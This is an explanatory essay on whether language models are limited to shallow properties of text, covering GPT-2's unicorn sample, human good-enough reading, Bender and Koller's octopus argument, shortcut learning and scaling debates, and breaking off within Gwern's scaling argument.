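# Shallow and deep properties in language model outputs: are models limited to what is noticeable at a glance?

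## What counts as a shallow or a deep property

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. They have produced fluent paragraphs since about 2019, and people have disagreed since then about how much of a text they take in. The fixed-limit view holds that the way developers build and train language models confines them to shallow properties of text, roughly those that a skimming reader notices or that simple statistics capture. The moving-limit view holds that this description fits only particular models at particular dates, and that models can capture deeper properties with larger size, more training and longer reasoning. Much of the disagreement depends on what "shallow" means, and the word has had several meanings from the start.

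In February 2019 OpenAI published samples of text from a new model, GPT-2. The best known continues a human-written paragraph about a scientist who finds a herd of unicorns in the Andes. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin (2019) reported that the samples looked normal to her as long as she skimmed, and the unicorn story passed for a science press release. When she paid attention, she noticed errors. The scientist names the unicorns after "their distinctive horn", but the next sentence describes them as "four-horned". Later, the unicorns may descend from a union of humans and unicorns, which is circular. In a Tolkien pastiche, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Another sample, about a resurrected John F. Kennedy, gives the volume of a human brain as one and a half cubic centimetres.

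According to *In the wake of Ovid's unicorn*, an academic paper on the episode, OpenAI admitted to picking these flattering samples, and the unicorn story came only after ten attempts. Constantin also knew that a machine had written what she was reading. But she mentions acquaintances who were asked to look for flaws and found none, so even careful readers can miss the nonsense.

Her essay relies on a contrast that the economist Robin Hanson drew in *Better Babblers*. Hanson treats knowing how to write as knowing how words correlate. At the lowest order, a writer knows which words are common. At the next, the writer knows which word tends to follow a given word, then a given pair, and so on. Knowledge at order *n* is an estimate of P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), the probability of a word given the *n* − 1 words before it. Counting in a large collection of text works for the lowest orders but fails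 at higher ones because the number of combinations grows too fast. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, most of which nobody has ever written. At higher orders, a learner has to generalise from combinations it has seen to new ones. Hanson thought that the machine learning of his day could do this for somewhat higher orders, given perhaps ten million examples per category. He also applied the scheme at larger scales, such as what kind of second sentence or chapter suits the first.

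On this account, "very high order correlations", the traces that a deep structure of knowledge leaves in text, remain out of reach. For Hanson, these traces are still statistical patterns, but they do not break down into small ones. The contrast therefore gives a reason why counting and modest generalisation will not be enough to capture them, without showing that no statistical learner could.

After eighteen years of grading essays, Hanson concluded that the median student mostly learns low-order correlations: which words to use, which go together, and which have pleasant associations. His evidence was that most students usually got exam questions wrong when the answer from deep structure differed from the one the correlations suggested. On every other question, both kinds of knowledge give the same answer, so a grader can't tell which one the student has. Hanson calls talk that relies mostly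 on low-order correlations "babbling", and he finds it in polite conversation, inspirational TED talks and what pundits say about quantum mechanics.

Constantin agrees about people and adds her own examples, such as job applicants who all seemed bright in an interview, though the vast majority could not solve a simple math problem. She told one commenter that unfocused humans "are probably doing something very similar to a bot". Some readers disagreed. One claimed to sense within a day or so how able a new group of classmates was, and Constantin conceded that she had probably assumed her own experience was universal. Another said they had rarely seen human blog posts as incoherent as GPT-2's output and asked for examples. This last objection has some force, because tired writers may string stock phrases together but seldom change an animal's anatomy from one sentence to the next.

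Neither Hanson nor Constantin held the fixed-limit view. Hanson expected machines to keep getting better at babbling and left the rest open. Sixteen months before GPT-2, Constantin (2017) guessed in *Distinctions in Types of Thought* that neural networks can do what people do effortlessly, such as recognising patterns, but not what takes people effort, such as following a chain of argument. She said she meant the systems of the time and was making no claim about what machines could ever do.

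### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In the main phase of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to "predict the next word, given all of the previous words", as quoted in the Seattle Review of Books' *AI is too good at writing* (2019).

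Developers measure a language model's progress in bits of surprise. The surprise at a token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. This is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and almost ten for 1/1,000. Training lowers the average surprise over all tokens, which is called the prediction loss. Learning any regularity that helps predict the next token lowers the loss, whether it is the spelling of a common word or the number of horns on an animal in the previous sentence. The spelling helps far more often and is easier to learn.

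Most publicly used models then go through further training on human preferences. As *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) describes the usual method, people rate the model's outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) on those ratings, and they use its scores to adjust the language model further. Freeburg argues that raters tend to favour prose that looks clear and well organised, so this training favours it too. Raters who skim will reward whatever looks good at a glance.

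Many recent models write intermediate text, called chain of thought, before they answer. To choose one token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. This limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces a token. Writing down intermediate results loosens the limit, because the model takes in its earlier tokens and can build on them. GPT-2, which had only next-token training, wrote the story without any intermediate text first.

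### Attention, span and steps

A shallow property is one that a reader or a program can recognise from a few local cues, without relating distant parts of the text or working anything out. A deep property, such as consistency, the validity of an argument or the coherence of a plot, depends on how the parts of a text fit together or how the text fits the world. The brain of one and a half cubic centimetres conflicts with facts about the world, while the horns contradict the previous sentence.

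Debates about shallowness tend to confuse this with how much attention a human reader needs to notice the property, which varies with who is reading and why. Constantin read a GPT-2 sample on Spanish history with interest and found it absurd, but a sample about video games, which bore her, looked unobjectionable. A fluent speaker also notices, without trying, grammatical mistakes that a beginner has to search for.

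Readers can also miss very simple properties of text. In *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018) recorded people's eye movements as they read sentences such as one in which Amanda "jumped off the the swing", and asked after each sentence whether it contained an error. A program can find the doubled word by comparing each word with the next. The readers caught it on 46% of trials, and on only 66% even when their eyes had rested on both copies. Readers seem to miss function words (the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "to") generally. *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions* reports an experiment in which people watched for the letter "e" while they read. They spotted it in 79% of content words, 73% of other function words and 67% of instances of "the". Readers who miss the word itself that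 often are unlikely to notice that an author uses it a little more than average, although the rate of such words can help to identify an author.

The em dash is just as simple, and readers do see it. In *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, Czuma (2026) studied 69,632 health-science preprints and chose the presence of at least one em dash as the main measure, partly because a reader can verify it at a glance. Czuma remarks that for a model the mark is "simply another token". The share of Discussion sections with at least one em dash rose from 4.23% before the release of ChatGPT to 11.58% afterwards, which no reader could have noticed from a single preprint. Even within one text, it is easier to see the dashes than to know whether there are too many. Freeburg counted 10.62 per 1,000 words in essays by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, against a mean of 3.23 in eight published essays by people, but the human essays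 ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

Hanson's orders of correlation are a different measure, based on how many words a property involves and how wide a stretch of text they span. The rate of function words has a wide span only in a trivial sense, since a program has to go through the whole text to compute it but can look at each word separately. Checking whether the murderer in chapter thirty could have been in the house in chapter two requires relating passages hundreds of pages apart.

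A property can also be deep because checking it takes many dependent steps, meaning steps that each need the result of an earlier one. Counting the em dashes in a long book takes many operations, but a hundred people could divide up the pages and add their tallies at the end. Checking a proof is harder to divide up, because whether a step is valid can depend on something established earlier. A schoolbook argument that 2 = 1 shows this. Let *a* = *b*, with neither of them zero. Then *a*² = *ab*, so *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*², which factors into (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling (*a* − *b*) gives *a* + *b* = *b*. Since *a* = *b*, this means 2*b* = *b*, and so 2 = 1. The cancellation looks valid on its own, but it divides by *a* − *b*, which the first line made equal to zero. In a research proof, the fact that rules out a step may be twenty pages back and may itself take several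 lemmas to establish.

| Property | Does a skimming reader notice? | Words and span | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent em dashes | Yes | One mark at a time | None beyond a count |
| Rate of common function words | No | One word at a time, over the whole text | None beyond a count |
| Unicorns with one horn, then four | Easily missed | A few words in two neighbouring sentences | A few |
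| An invalid step in a long proof | No | Many statements, perhaps pages apart | Many |

The unicorns are a borderline case. "Four-horned" comes only four words after "horn", so a program that looks at five words at a time could see both, and it clashes with the noun it describes. Still, to notice the contradiction, a reader has to take the two sentences to be about the same animals, read "their distinctive horn" as one horn each, and compare one with four. The contradiction is therefore a deep property, but only barely. The example supports less than people sometimes claim, because a model could learn to avoid this mistake and still be very bad at proofs.

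Some critics say that models pick up "what you would notice at a glance", and others say that models pick up "simple statistics". Both groups would expect models to pick up the use of em dashes, but only the second would expect them to pick up the rate of a function word like "the", which is a very simple statistic that no one notices.

### Carrying, reporting and producing

"Picks up" is also ambiguous, because a model can carry, report or produce a property. A model carries a property when its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to the next token, contain information about that property. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. A model reports a property when it correctly answers a question about it, such as whether a story is consistent or whether one person wrote both letters. It produces a property when the text it writes has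 that property.

People can carry information that they cannot report. In blindsight, which Constantin discusses in her 2017 essay, some blind patients guess an object's position far better than chance while sincerely denying that they see anything. The information guides what they do, but they cannot report it as something they saw. Constantin guessed that machine-learning systems of the time always operated on blindsight. By contrast, in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, Huang and Staub (2021) review studies from their own laboratory and find that when readers overlook an error, their eye movements generally show no sign that it registered. Eye movements are a coarse measure, and an error may register without slowing the eyes, but this evidence suggests that readers who fail to report an error usually don't carry information about it either.

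Producing or avoiding a property is different from detecting it. Freeburg asked four models for 1,000-word essays and measured what happened when the instructions banned markdown (the symbols that mark headings, bullet points and bold type), and then em dashes as well. All four models stopped using markdown completely. GPT-4.1 went from 11.51 em dashes per 1,000 words to 8.20 under the markdown ban and 3.86 when em dashes were also banned. Under the em dash ban, DeepSeek V3 still wrote 1.57 per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote none. This probably doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 can't detect an em dash, since Freeburg didn't test whether the models could find them. The rates are also rough, with only ten essays per condition. Still, if a model keeps a habit after being told to drop it, that is at least weak evidence about what it can perceive.

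Later training can also change what a model produces without much effect on what it could detect. Freeburg compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one after only next-token training and one after the later stages as well. The early version wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the later version wrote none. GPT-5.4 uses them at about a seventh of GPT-4.1's rate, which Freeburg attributes to deliberate tuning.

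Constantin's samples show that GPT-2 failed to keep its unicorns consistent in the text it produced. They don't show whether its activations represented the number of horns, and nobody in her discussion asked the model how many there were. Success at producing, representing or recognizing a property doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a model might find a contradiction in somebody else's story and still write one into its own.

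### Good-enough reading in humans

Psycholinguists use "deep" and "shallow" to describe how a reader processes a sentence, which can be confused with properties of the sentence itself. *On the Shallow Processing (Dis)Advantage* describes the two extremes of their debate. The linguist Marantz holds that people can build a mental representation of a sentence only by using grammar, while Ferreira holds that readers often manage with simple rules of thumb.

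Ferreira and colleagues named this "good-enough" processing in 2002, and *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) reviews two decades of work on it. After reading "While Ana dressed the baby played in the crib", people tend to believe that Ana dressed the baby, although grammatically she dressed herself. After "The dog was bitten by the man", they often think the dog did the biting. *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing* recounts a finding that people rated a doubly nested sentence as easier to understand when it lacked a grammatically required verb phrase.

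One experiment in Frances's review resembles the four-horned unicorn example. Volunteers read sentences containing a wrong word while researchers recorded their brain activity. The recordings showed the N400, an electrical response to words that fit their context badly, when a record shop owner wanted to sell more "letters", but not when a court gave a ten-year sentence to "the victim". "Victim" fits in a sentence about a trial, so a reader notices the mistake only by working out who is going to prison. A later response, around 800 milliseconds after the word, appeared for both mistakes.

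People read more carefully when the task requires it. In some studies, people read a sentence faster when it left open whether a maid or a princess had scratched herself than when it was unambiguous, apparently because they never decided which one it was. In the study with native English speakers, this happened only when they expected superficial questions. Comparing a model with a human reader therefore means little unless we know what the human was reading for.

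Frances judges the theory in its present form too vague to falsify. Of 531 works that cited the 2002 paper, only 21 tested its claims directly on healthy adults, and the results are mixed. There is fairly good evidence that readers often process sentences shallowly, but it is much less clear which rules of thumb they use.

Asami and Sugawara (2024) ran into that problem in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*. They showed 304 native English speakers sentences such as "The ball kicked the boy", removed each sentence from the screen, and asked a yes-or-no question about who had done what. The standard account predicts that implausible sentences will mislead people, but plausibility made little difference (87.9% correct for plausible sentences, 85.4% for implausible ones). Whether the right answer was "yes" or "no" mattered more. The readers' majority answer was correct for 96.7% of the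 "yes" items and 76.5% of the "no" items. As the number of clauses rose from one to two to three, accuracy on the "no" items fell from 86.9% to 75.4% to 67.3%, while accuracy on the "yes" items stayed near 100%. Asami and Sugawara infer that people remembered the words but not the grammar, and said "yes" whenever the question contained words they had just seen. Such word overlap is a shortcut, a cue that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't make it right.

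## The case that models pick up only shallow properties

People who think language models are limited to shallow properties give at least four independent reasons. These concern what any learner could get from text, what training rewards, how models fail as they grow, and how much computation a new idea requires.

### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) make the most ambitious argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. People usually communicate about something outside language, such as a window they want open. A language model, as Bender and Koller use the term, learns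 only by predicting strings, so it is trained on many examples of *e* but no pairs.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if A survived long enough.

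Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with the bear emergency, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would probably do much better. That would make the bear emergency a poor test, but it wouldn't refute the definition, because A might still be the only one connecting the words to actual sticks.

Bender and Koller's second example is about code. Suppose developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs, and then ask it for the output of a new program. Bender and Koller agree that this test is unfair because the training data lacks the necessary information, and say that this is their point. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get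 at the meaning of Java this way if its developers had equipped it to recognise unit tests, but they count that as partial grounding (a connection to something outside the text) rather than learning from form alone. They make similar exceptions for text paired with photographs and for data in which people have marked one sentence as following from another. They may have conceded more than they intended, because ordinary prose is full of questions followed by answers and plans followed by outcomes, and it isn't obvious why a learner would need special equipment to use them.

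Bender and Koller say that no amount of text would be enough, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a learner that doesn't understand can still generalise instead of memorising. Hanson already thought machines could generalise to some extent.

The argument also covers less of the dispute about shallowness than its fame suggests. Bender and Koller allow that the octopus could write text that is "internally coherent", and that a learner could perhaps get a kind of deep syntax from form alone. The four-horned unicorns are a contradiction within the text, and the octopus could learn that writers avoid such contradictions. On this account, it can't learn how a text relates to the world.

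*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its slogan. It described language models as stitching together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". (Stochastic means random.) Bender put the point more strongly in a lecture covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 ball. This can't be literally true, because models do better on easy questions than on hard ones and a Magic 8 ball doesn't. It makes more sense as a claim that predicting text is not the same as aiming at the truth.

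Underwood (2021), in *latent spaces of culture*, replied that the absence of an intention behind a text doesn't trouble him as a historian, because historians routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs, ruins and other patterns that never had a single author with a clear purpose. This defends readers who find meaning in a model's output, but it leaves open whether the model has picked up any meaning.

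A more direct reply is that Bender and Koller have the wrong theory of meaning. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) notes that people understand "justice", although there is no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", although there can't be one. Even a postage stamp doesn't need any of the physical features that come to mind. A country could make its stamps of clear glass or track them entirely online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so acquaintance with stamps can't determine the concept. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, everybody knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. This view of meaning is called conceptual role theory, and it holds that a concept's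 meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts. Text contains many clues to those relations because people who had the concepts wrote it.

We then have to test whether a model has captured the relations, because we can't tell from its architecture and training data. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space, meaning which colours lie close to which. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often correctly places the parts of a protein that surround a zinc ion, even though it was never shown one. Their third example is a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a single measurement repeated over time. These examples don't prove that text contains enough information about the world, but they suggest that intuition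 is a bad guide to what a learner can't recover from text.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that appealing to people's conception of the world instead of the world itself only weakens the demand for reference, and still doesn't explain how a model's words connect with anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an answer from Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. The same paper describes a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

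Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. Both sides therefore expect it to fail if someone asks it to pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, but they disagree about how much of the meaning it lacks. The missing part hardly matters for many deep properties of text. For example, a reader can check a murderer's whereabouts in a novel without having seen the house.

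A current version of the argument focuses on models' lack of social life, whereas Bender and Koller focused on their lack of contact with the physical world. According to Nation.Cymru's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models*, the computer scientist Simon Thorne and his co-authors list 13 weaknesses of language models in the journal *AI & Society*. They argue that people learn through education and membership of communities when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty, which they call a "classroom sensibility". They say models instead have a "response imperative" and answer whether or not they have a basis for an answer. This plausibly explains why models make things up, but its bearing on shallowness is less clear, because a system could answer too readily and still be able to follow a long argument.

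### Shortcuts

Even if text contains what a model needs, the model may not learn it when something easier works nearly as well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from across machine learning. Image classifiers recognised cows by the grass around them, so they missed a cow on a beach. A system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to tell which hospital an image came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to predict the disease.

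Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that gives the right answers on a network's training data and on new examples from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the rule the designers intended still works. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network relied on position, and when they removed that clue, it did no better than random guessing.

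The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 arguments, half of them valid, and the presence or absence of the word "not" happens to match the label in 950 of them. A model that uses only this cue scores 95%, and only 50 items contradict the cue. The model also scores 95% on new items from the same source, so ordinary testing doesn't show that it relies on the cue. On a test set where the cue points to the wrong label in 95% of items, the same model scores 5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that had learned to check arguments would do equally well on both test sets.

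Once the model uses the cue, the remaining loss determines how strongly training still favours learning the real rule. Without any information, the model's loss is one bit per label. If it gives a probability of 0.95 to the label the cue suggests, its loss is −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits, on each of the 950 ordinary items, and −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, on each of the 50 exceptions. The average is 0.29 bits, so relying on one word has removed about 71% of the loss. But the exceptions now make up about three quarters of what remains (216 of 286 bits), so further training will strongly favour getting them right. The model can do that by learning to check arguments or by memorising the fifty items.

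Something similar happened with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It did surprisingly well at picking the line of reasoning that supports an argument. Bender and Koller recount how Niven and Kao then added a negated version of each item, so that words like "not" appeared equally often with either answer, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues found that when BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it relied on the words the two sentences had in common. On items where this word overlap pointed to the wrong answer, BERT scored well below chance, as in the example with reversed cues. Asami and Sugawara's human readers relied on word overlap in much the same way.

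Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to a principle of least effort. The usual training methods favour simple rules, and once a network has a simple predictor, the usual loss does little to make it learn anything more. They add that larger datasets don't remove the opportunities for shortcuts, because the regularities are often real. Cows, for example, do mostly stand on grass. Adapting a rule from animal psychology, they recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance.

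"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" also states that networks can acquire high-level abilities. Rats and students take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to tell the colours in a maze apart were smelling the paint, and a student who has learned a chapter by rote may beat one who understood it in a multiple-choice exam. A different network design can sometimes prevent a shortcut. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, couldn't have told stars from moons by the corners they appeared in.

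Another reply, specific to language models, is that a cue that works in a thousand arguments on one task helps a model little in predicting the whole web, where lowering the loss further takes better and better rules. Geirhos and colleagues had already pointed to a counterexample, since BERT and GPT-2 both had such broad training first and still relied on shortcuts. Both models are tiny by current standards, though, and researchers now look for shortcuts in newer ones by rewording problems without changing their answers.

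Krishnan (2025) argues in *Epicycles All The Way Down* that models still often learn a program that fits the data but is not the one that produced it, because many different programs can produce the same pattern. The title refers to the extra circles that Ptolemy's followers added to their model of the planets to match the observations, without arriving at the law of gravity.

Krishnan trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have 2³ = 8 possible states, so eight bits specify the whole rule. A model that has only approximated the rule may get most cells right, but a single wrong cell can spoil three in the next row and five in the row after that. Krishnan takes these tests, and similar ones on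 combinations of waves, as evidence that models fit patterns without finding the rule. He also cites a study in which models predicted the orbits of planets by approximation, without finding the law behind them. Results from small networks built for one task are weak evidence about the largest models, and Krishnan includes a caveat from two chatbots that the orbit study shows only that the network did not learn the law with ordinary next-token training.

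Krishnan expects chain of thought to help, because a model that starts from a wrong pattern can detect and correct the error. But the model's way of reasoning was also learned from patterns, so in his view the same problem affects its reasoning.

### Longer stretches, the same failures

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021), a blogger who had read tens of thousands of model outputs, argued that bigger models write for longer before they stop making sense, but that when they do stop, the result is as senseless as before. His example comes from GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI had released a year earlier. The output starts as an almost word-for-word copy of a Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film, then the plot summary drifts into fan fiction. Bellatrix kills Dumbledore, Harry later wakes up and finds him in the hospital wing,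 and the text ends as a cheerful film review.

He sums this up by saying that scaling "converges pointwise but not uniformly". A sequence of functions *f*₁, *f*₂, … converges pointwise to *f* if the error |*f*ₙ(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| goes to zero at each point *x*. It converges uniformly if even the largest error over all the points goes to zero. He compares scaling to approximating a square wave, a signal that jumps back and forth between two values, by adding up more and more smooth waves. At any fixed distance from a jump, the error goes to zero. Right beside the jump, the sum always overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height, and adding waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without making it smaller. For language models, *n* is the size of the model and the points are the places where a text could go wrong. A large enough model will avoid the error at any given place, but every model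 still fails somewhere, as badly as smaller models do.

This would explain why GPT-3's output can seem so strange and yet be so hard to tell from human writing. If human judges are right about the source of a news story only 52% of the time, it may be because most stories are unremarkable and an occasional one is something no person would have written, rather than because every story is nearly perfect. Similarly, two students can each get half the questions on a maths test wrong for different reasons. One never learned half the material, and the other can do every problem but fails when a question says "solve for X" instead of "find X". nostalgebraist thinks models fail mostly in the second way, at random, or because they are imitating a writer who makes mistakes.

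How much this matters depends on how much a model can write between failures. If one model goes hopelessly wrong every 200 words on average and another every 2,000, the second will often finish a news story without failing, but it will certainly go wrong in a novel. If the average were a hundred million words, few readers would ever see a failure, and it would matter little in practice that the failures were still of the same kind.

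The essay also objects to how people measured these models. Giving GPT-3 a prompt and marking its answer assumes that the model produces the best answer it can. But it was trained to continue text, including text by people who are ignorant or confused, so it may write something else even when it could produce the right answer. nostalgebraist compares this to finding out what a mouse knows about a maze, which requires putting food at the end. The equivalent for a language model is to train it a little further on the task, which gives it a clear signal about what to do. After this kind of training, the larger version of BERT, which is about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks in OpenAI's comparison. GPT-3 had only a prompt with some solved examples. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts revealed, or most of its size had added very little.

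Prompting could also exaggerate the benefits of size. Larger models are better at inferring the task from the prompt, which can look like greater skill at the task itself. Another blogger, janus, found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation and had instead written a blank line or another French phrase. Solved examples seem to have helped by identifying the task for a model that could already translate.

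The two halves of the essay are hard to reconcile. If a model's output is poor evidence of what it can do, then tens of thousands of samples show what it produces but are poor evidence that it lacks stable abilities, however many of them end like the Harry Potter plot. The complaint about prompting has also weakened somewhat since 2021, because training on human ratings reduces a model's uncertainty about what the user wants.

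When nostalgebraist published the unfinished draft that November, he added a note that he no longer fully endorsed all its claims. He had written that nobody knew what GPT-3-style models could do under better tests, but he had since read a paper that described such a test and found GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. He had also written that abilities almost never appear suddenly as models grow. Preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, included two tasks on which performance improved smoothly and two on which it jumped at around 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Such jumps are hard to reconcile with the idea that size only makes old abilities more reliable. Some still share his impression of the failures, however. Krishnan wrote in 2025 that each failure of a language model is "alien in its own way", and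 that models still make silly mistakes because they often haven't learned the underlying rule.

### The cost of a new insight

In a 2025 essay, Lunt uses "deep" to describe a way of solving problems rather than a property of text. He considers problems in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially, such as chess. There are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, far too many to search, but only about 10⁴⁰ without obvious blunders. People play well because centuries of play have taught them which moves to ignore. Lunt calls such discoveries critical insights. He defines shallow thinking as using existing insights and deep thinking as finding new ones, and argues that language models can do hardly any deep thinking because of their architecture.

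Lunt's example of deep thinking is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human examples. It played millions of games against itself in three days and became better than any person. Lunt estimates that this training took 10 to 100 billion times as much computation as the trained program uses to play a single game. In his view the training was the deep part, and the finished network only applies the results. A language model is also a finished network. Its layers detect patterns learned in training, and it does nothing equivalent to playing those millions of practice games. Lunt thinks that to make discoveries while in use, a system would have to keep learning as it runs, with perhaps a million times more computation than GPT-4.5 had. If the available computation grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, reaching that level would take about 17 years.

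All of this is hard to check from the outside, because when a model solves a difficult problem, the key insight may have come from something similar that a person solved and wrote down years ago. Lunt admits that he can't usually tell. He proposes a test with randomly generated games. Two players take turns choosing between two moves, a compact set of rules determines how the game passes among 2ⁿ possible states, and the model has to say whether the first player can force a win within a given number of steps. Knowledge of chess or of earlier random games would not help. The test is a good idea, but Lunt didn't run it because he thought a language model would obviously fail. The evidence he does offer is that models have never given him a new insight in his own work.

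An earlier post by Lunt, *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, drew a reply apparently from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Lunt credits with a similar point. The commenter argued that chain of thought already lets models make intellectual progress and, with enough training, is probably sufficient. If it isn't, several groups are working on recurrent designs, in which a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself without having to put every intermediate result into words. The commenter expected companies to invest heavily in these designs once it became clear that the lack of them was holding models back.

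Lunt accepts much of this. He agrees that a model with a large enough scratchpad could in theory teach itself chess by writing out games move by move and noting what it learned. He even agrees that "basically any architecture" would work at sufficient scale. But he expects this to take absurd resources, because an insight about one exponential problem may not help with the next. He and his critic therefore disagree mainly about how long it will take. Lunt thinks more than ten years, and the reply suggests less.

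There is also evidence that a system can search for new insights without anything like a million-fold increase in computing power. Krishnan includes a footnote in which the language model Claude cites AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, two systems that found new mathematical proofs by combining search with learned judgments about which lines of reasoning were promising. Lunt could still take these systems as support for his view that a language model alone isn't enough, since they add a search procedure to a network.

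Lunt's argument is about finding solutions, not recognising them, and it assumes that checking a solution is much easier than coming up with one. A model that never produced an original idea could still detect that a step in someone else's proof divides by zero. It would then be a shallow thinker in Lunt's sense but good at detecting deep properties.

### What would be permanent

Only Bender and Koller's argument implies a permanent limit, and only for systems trained on form alone. If they are right about meaning, no amount of text or increase in size would overcome that limit, but training on images, labelled examples or the results of running code might. Many current models train on at least one of these, so the question for them is how much they learn from such data. Thorne and his co-authors call the weaknesses they list fundamental but attribute them to how models learn now, so different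 training might remove some of them.

The evidence on shortcuts suggests that a network will usually take an easy cue if there is one, though how often depends on the data, the design and the training method. Krishnan's view is similar, except that he doubts scale will be enough without some change to how models work. He writes that models sometimes do find the underlying rule, but he answers "Not yet" on whether they can adapt to whatever jobs people think up.

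nostalgebraist is harder to place. His comparison with the square wave suggests a permanent limit, since the overshoot never goes away however many waves one adds. Yet in the same essay he accepts that more computation and data could in principle take a model all the way to understanding every pattern in its training text, and objects only that nobody knows how much that would take. Lunt is in the same position despite his emphasis on architecture. Both of them are making forecasts about cost, and forecasts of that kind can turn out wrong within a few years.

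## The case that the limit moves as models improve

Supporters of the moving-limit view point out that training rewards a model for lowering its prediction loss. A model learns the easy regularities first, so the remaining loss must come from harder ones, and further training rewards the model for learning those. If larger models and longer training keep lowering the loss, then what a model misses this year is weak evidence of what later models will miss.

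### The loss that remains

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern set out this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. He describes training as a series of stages and gives rough figures for the loss in bits per character. An untrained model starts at 8. Learning which letters are common and how often spaces occur lowers the loss to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words, such as the nautical terms that cluster in sea stories, takes it below 3. At about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, although the model may still write that Washington was president after Jefferson. Between 1 and 2 bits, the output sounds human for a few sentences but then contradicts itself, for example by describing a living character as dead.

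People reach about 0.7 bits on the same guessing task. Gwern thinks that "the last bits are deepest" and that the gap between the model and these people consists of everything the model still doesn't understand, such as the fact that ice cream in a freezer won't melt.

A wrong pronoun has very little effect on a model's average loss, although any reader would notice it immediately. Suppose one model guesses at random between "he" and "she" in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", while another always gets the pronoun right. The second model saves one bit, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters.

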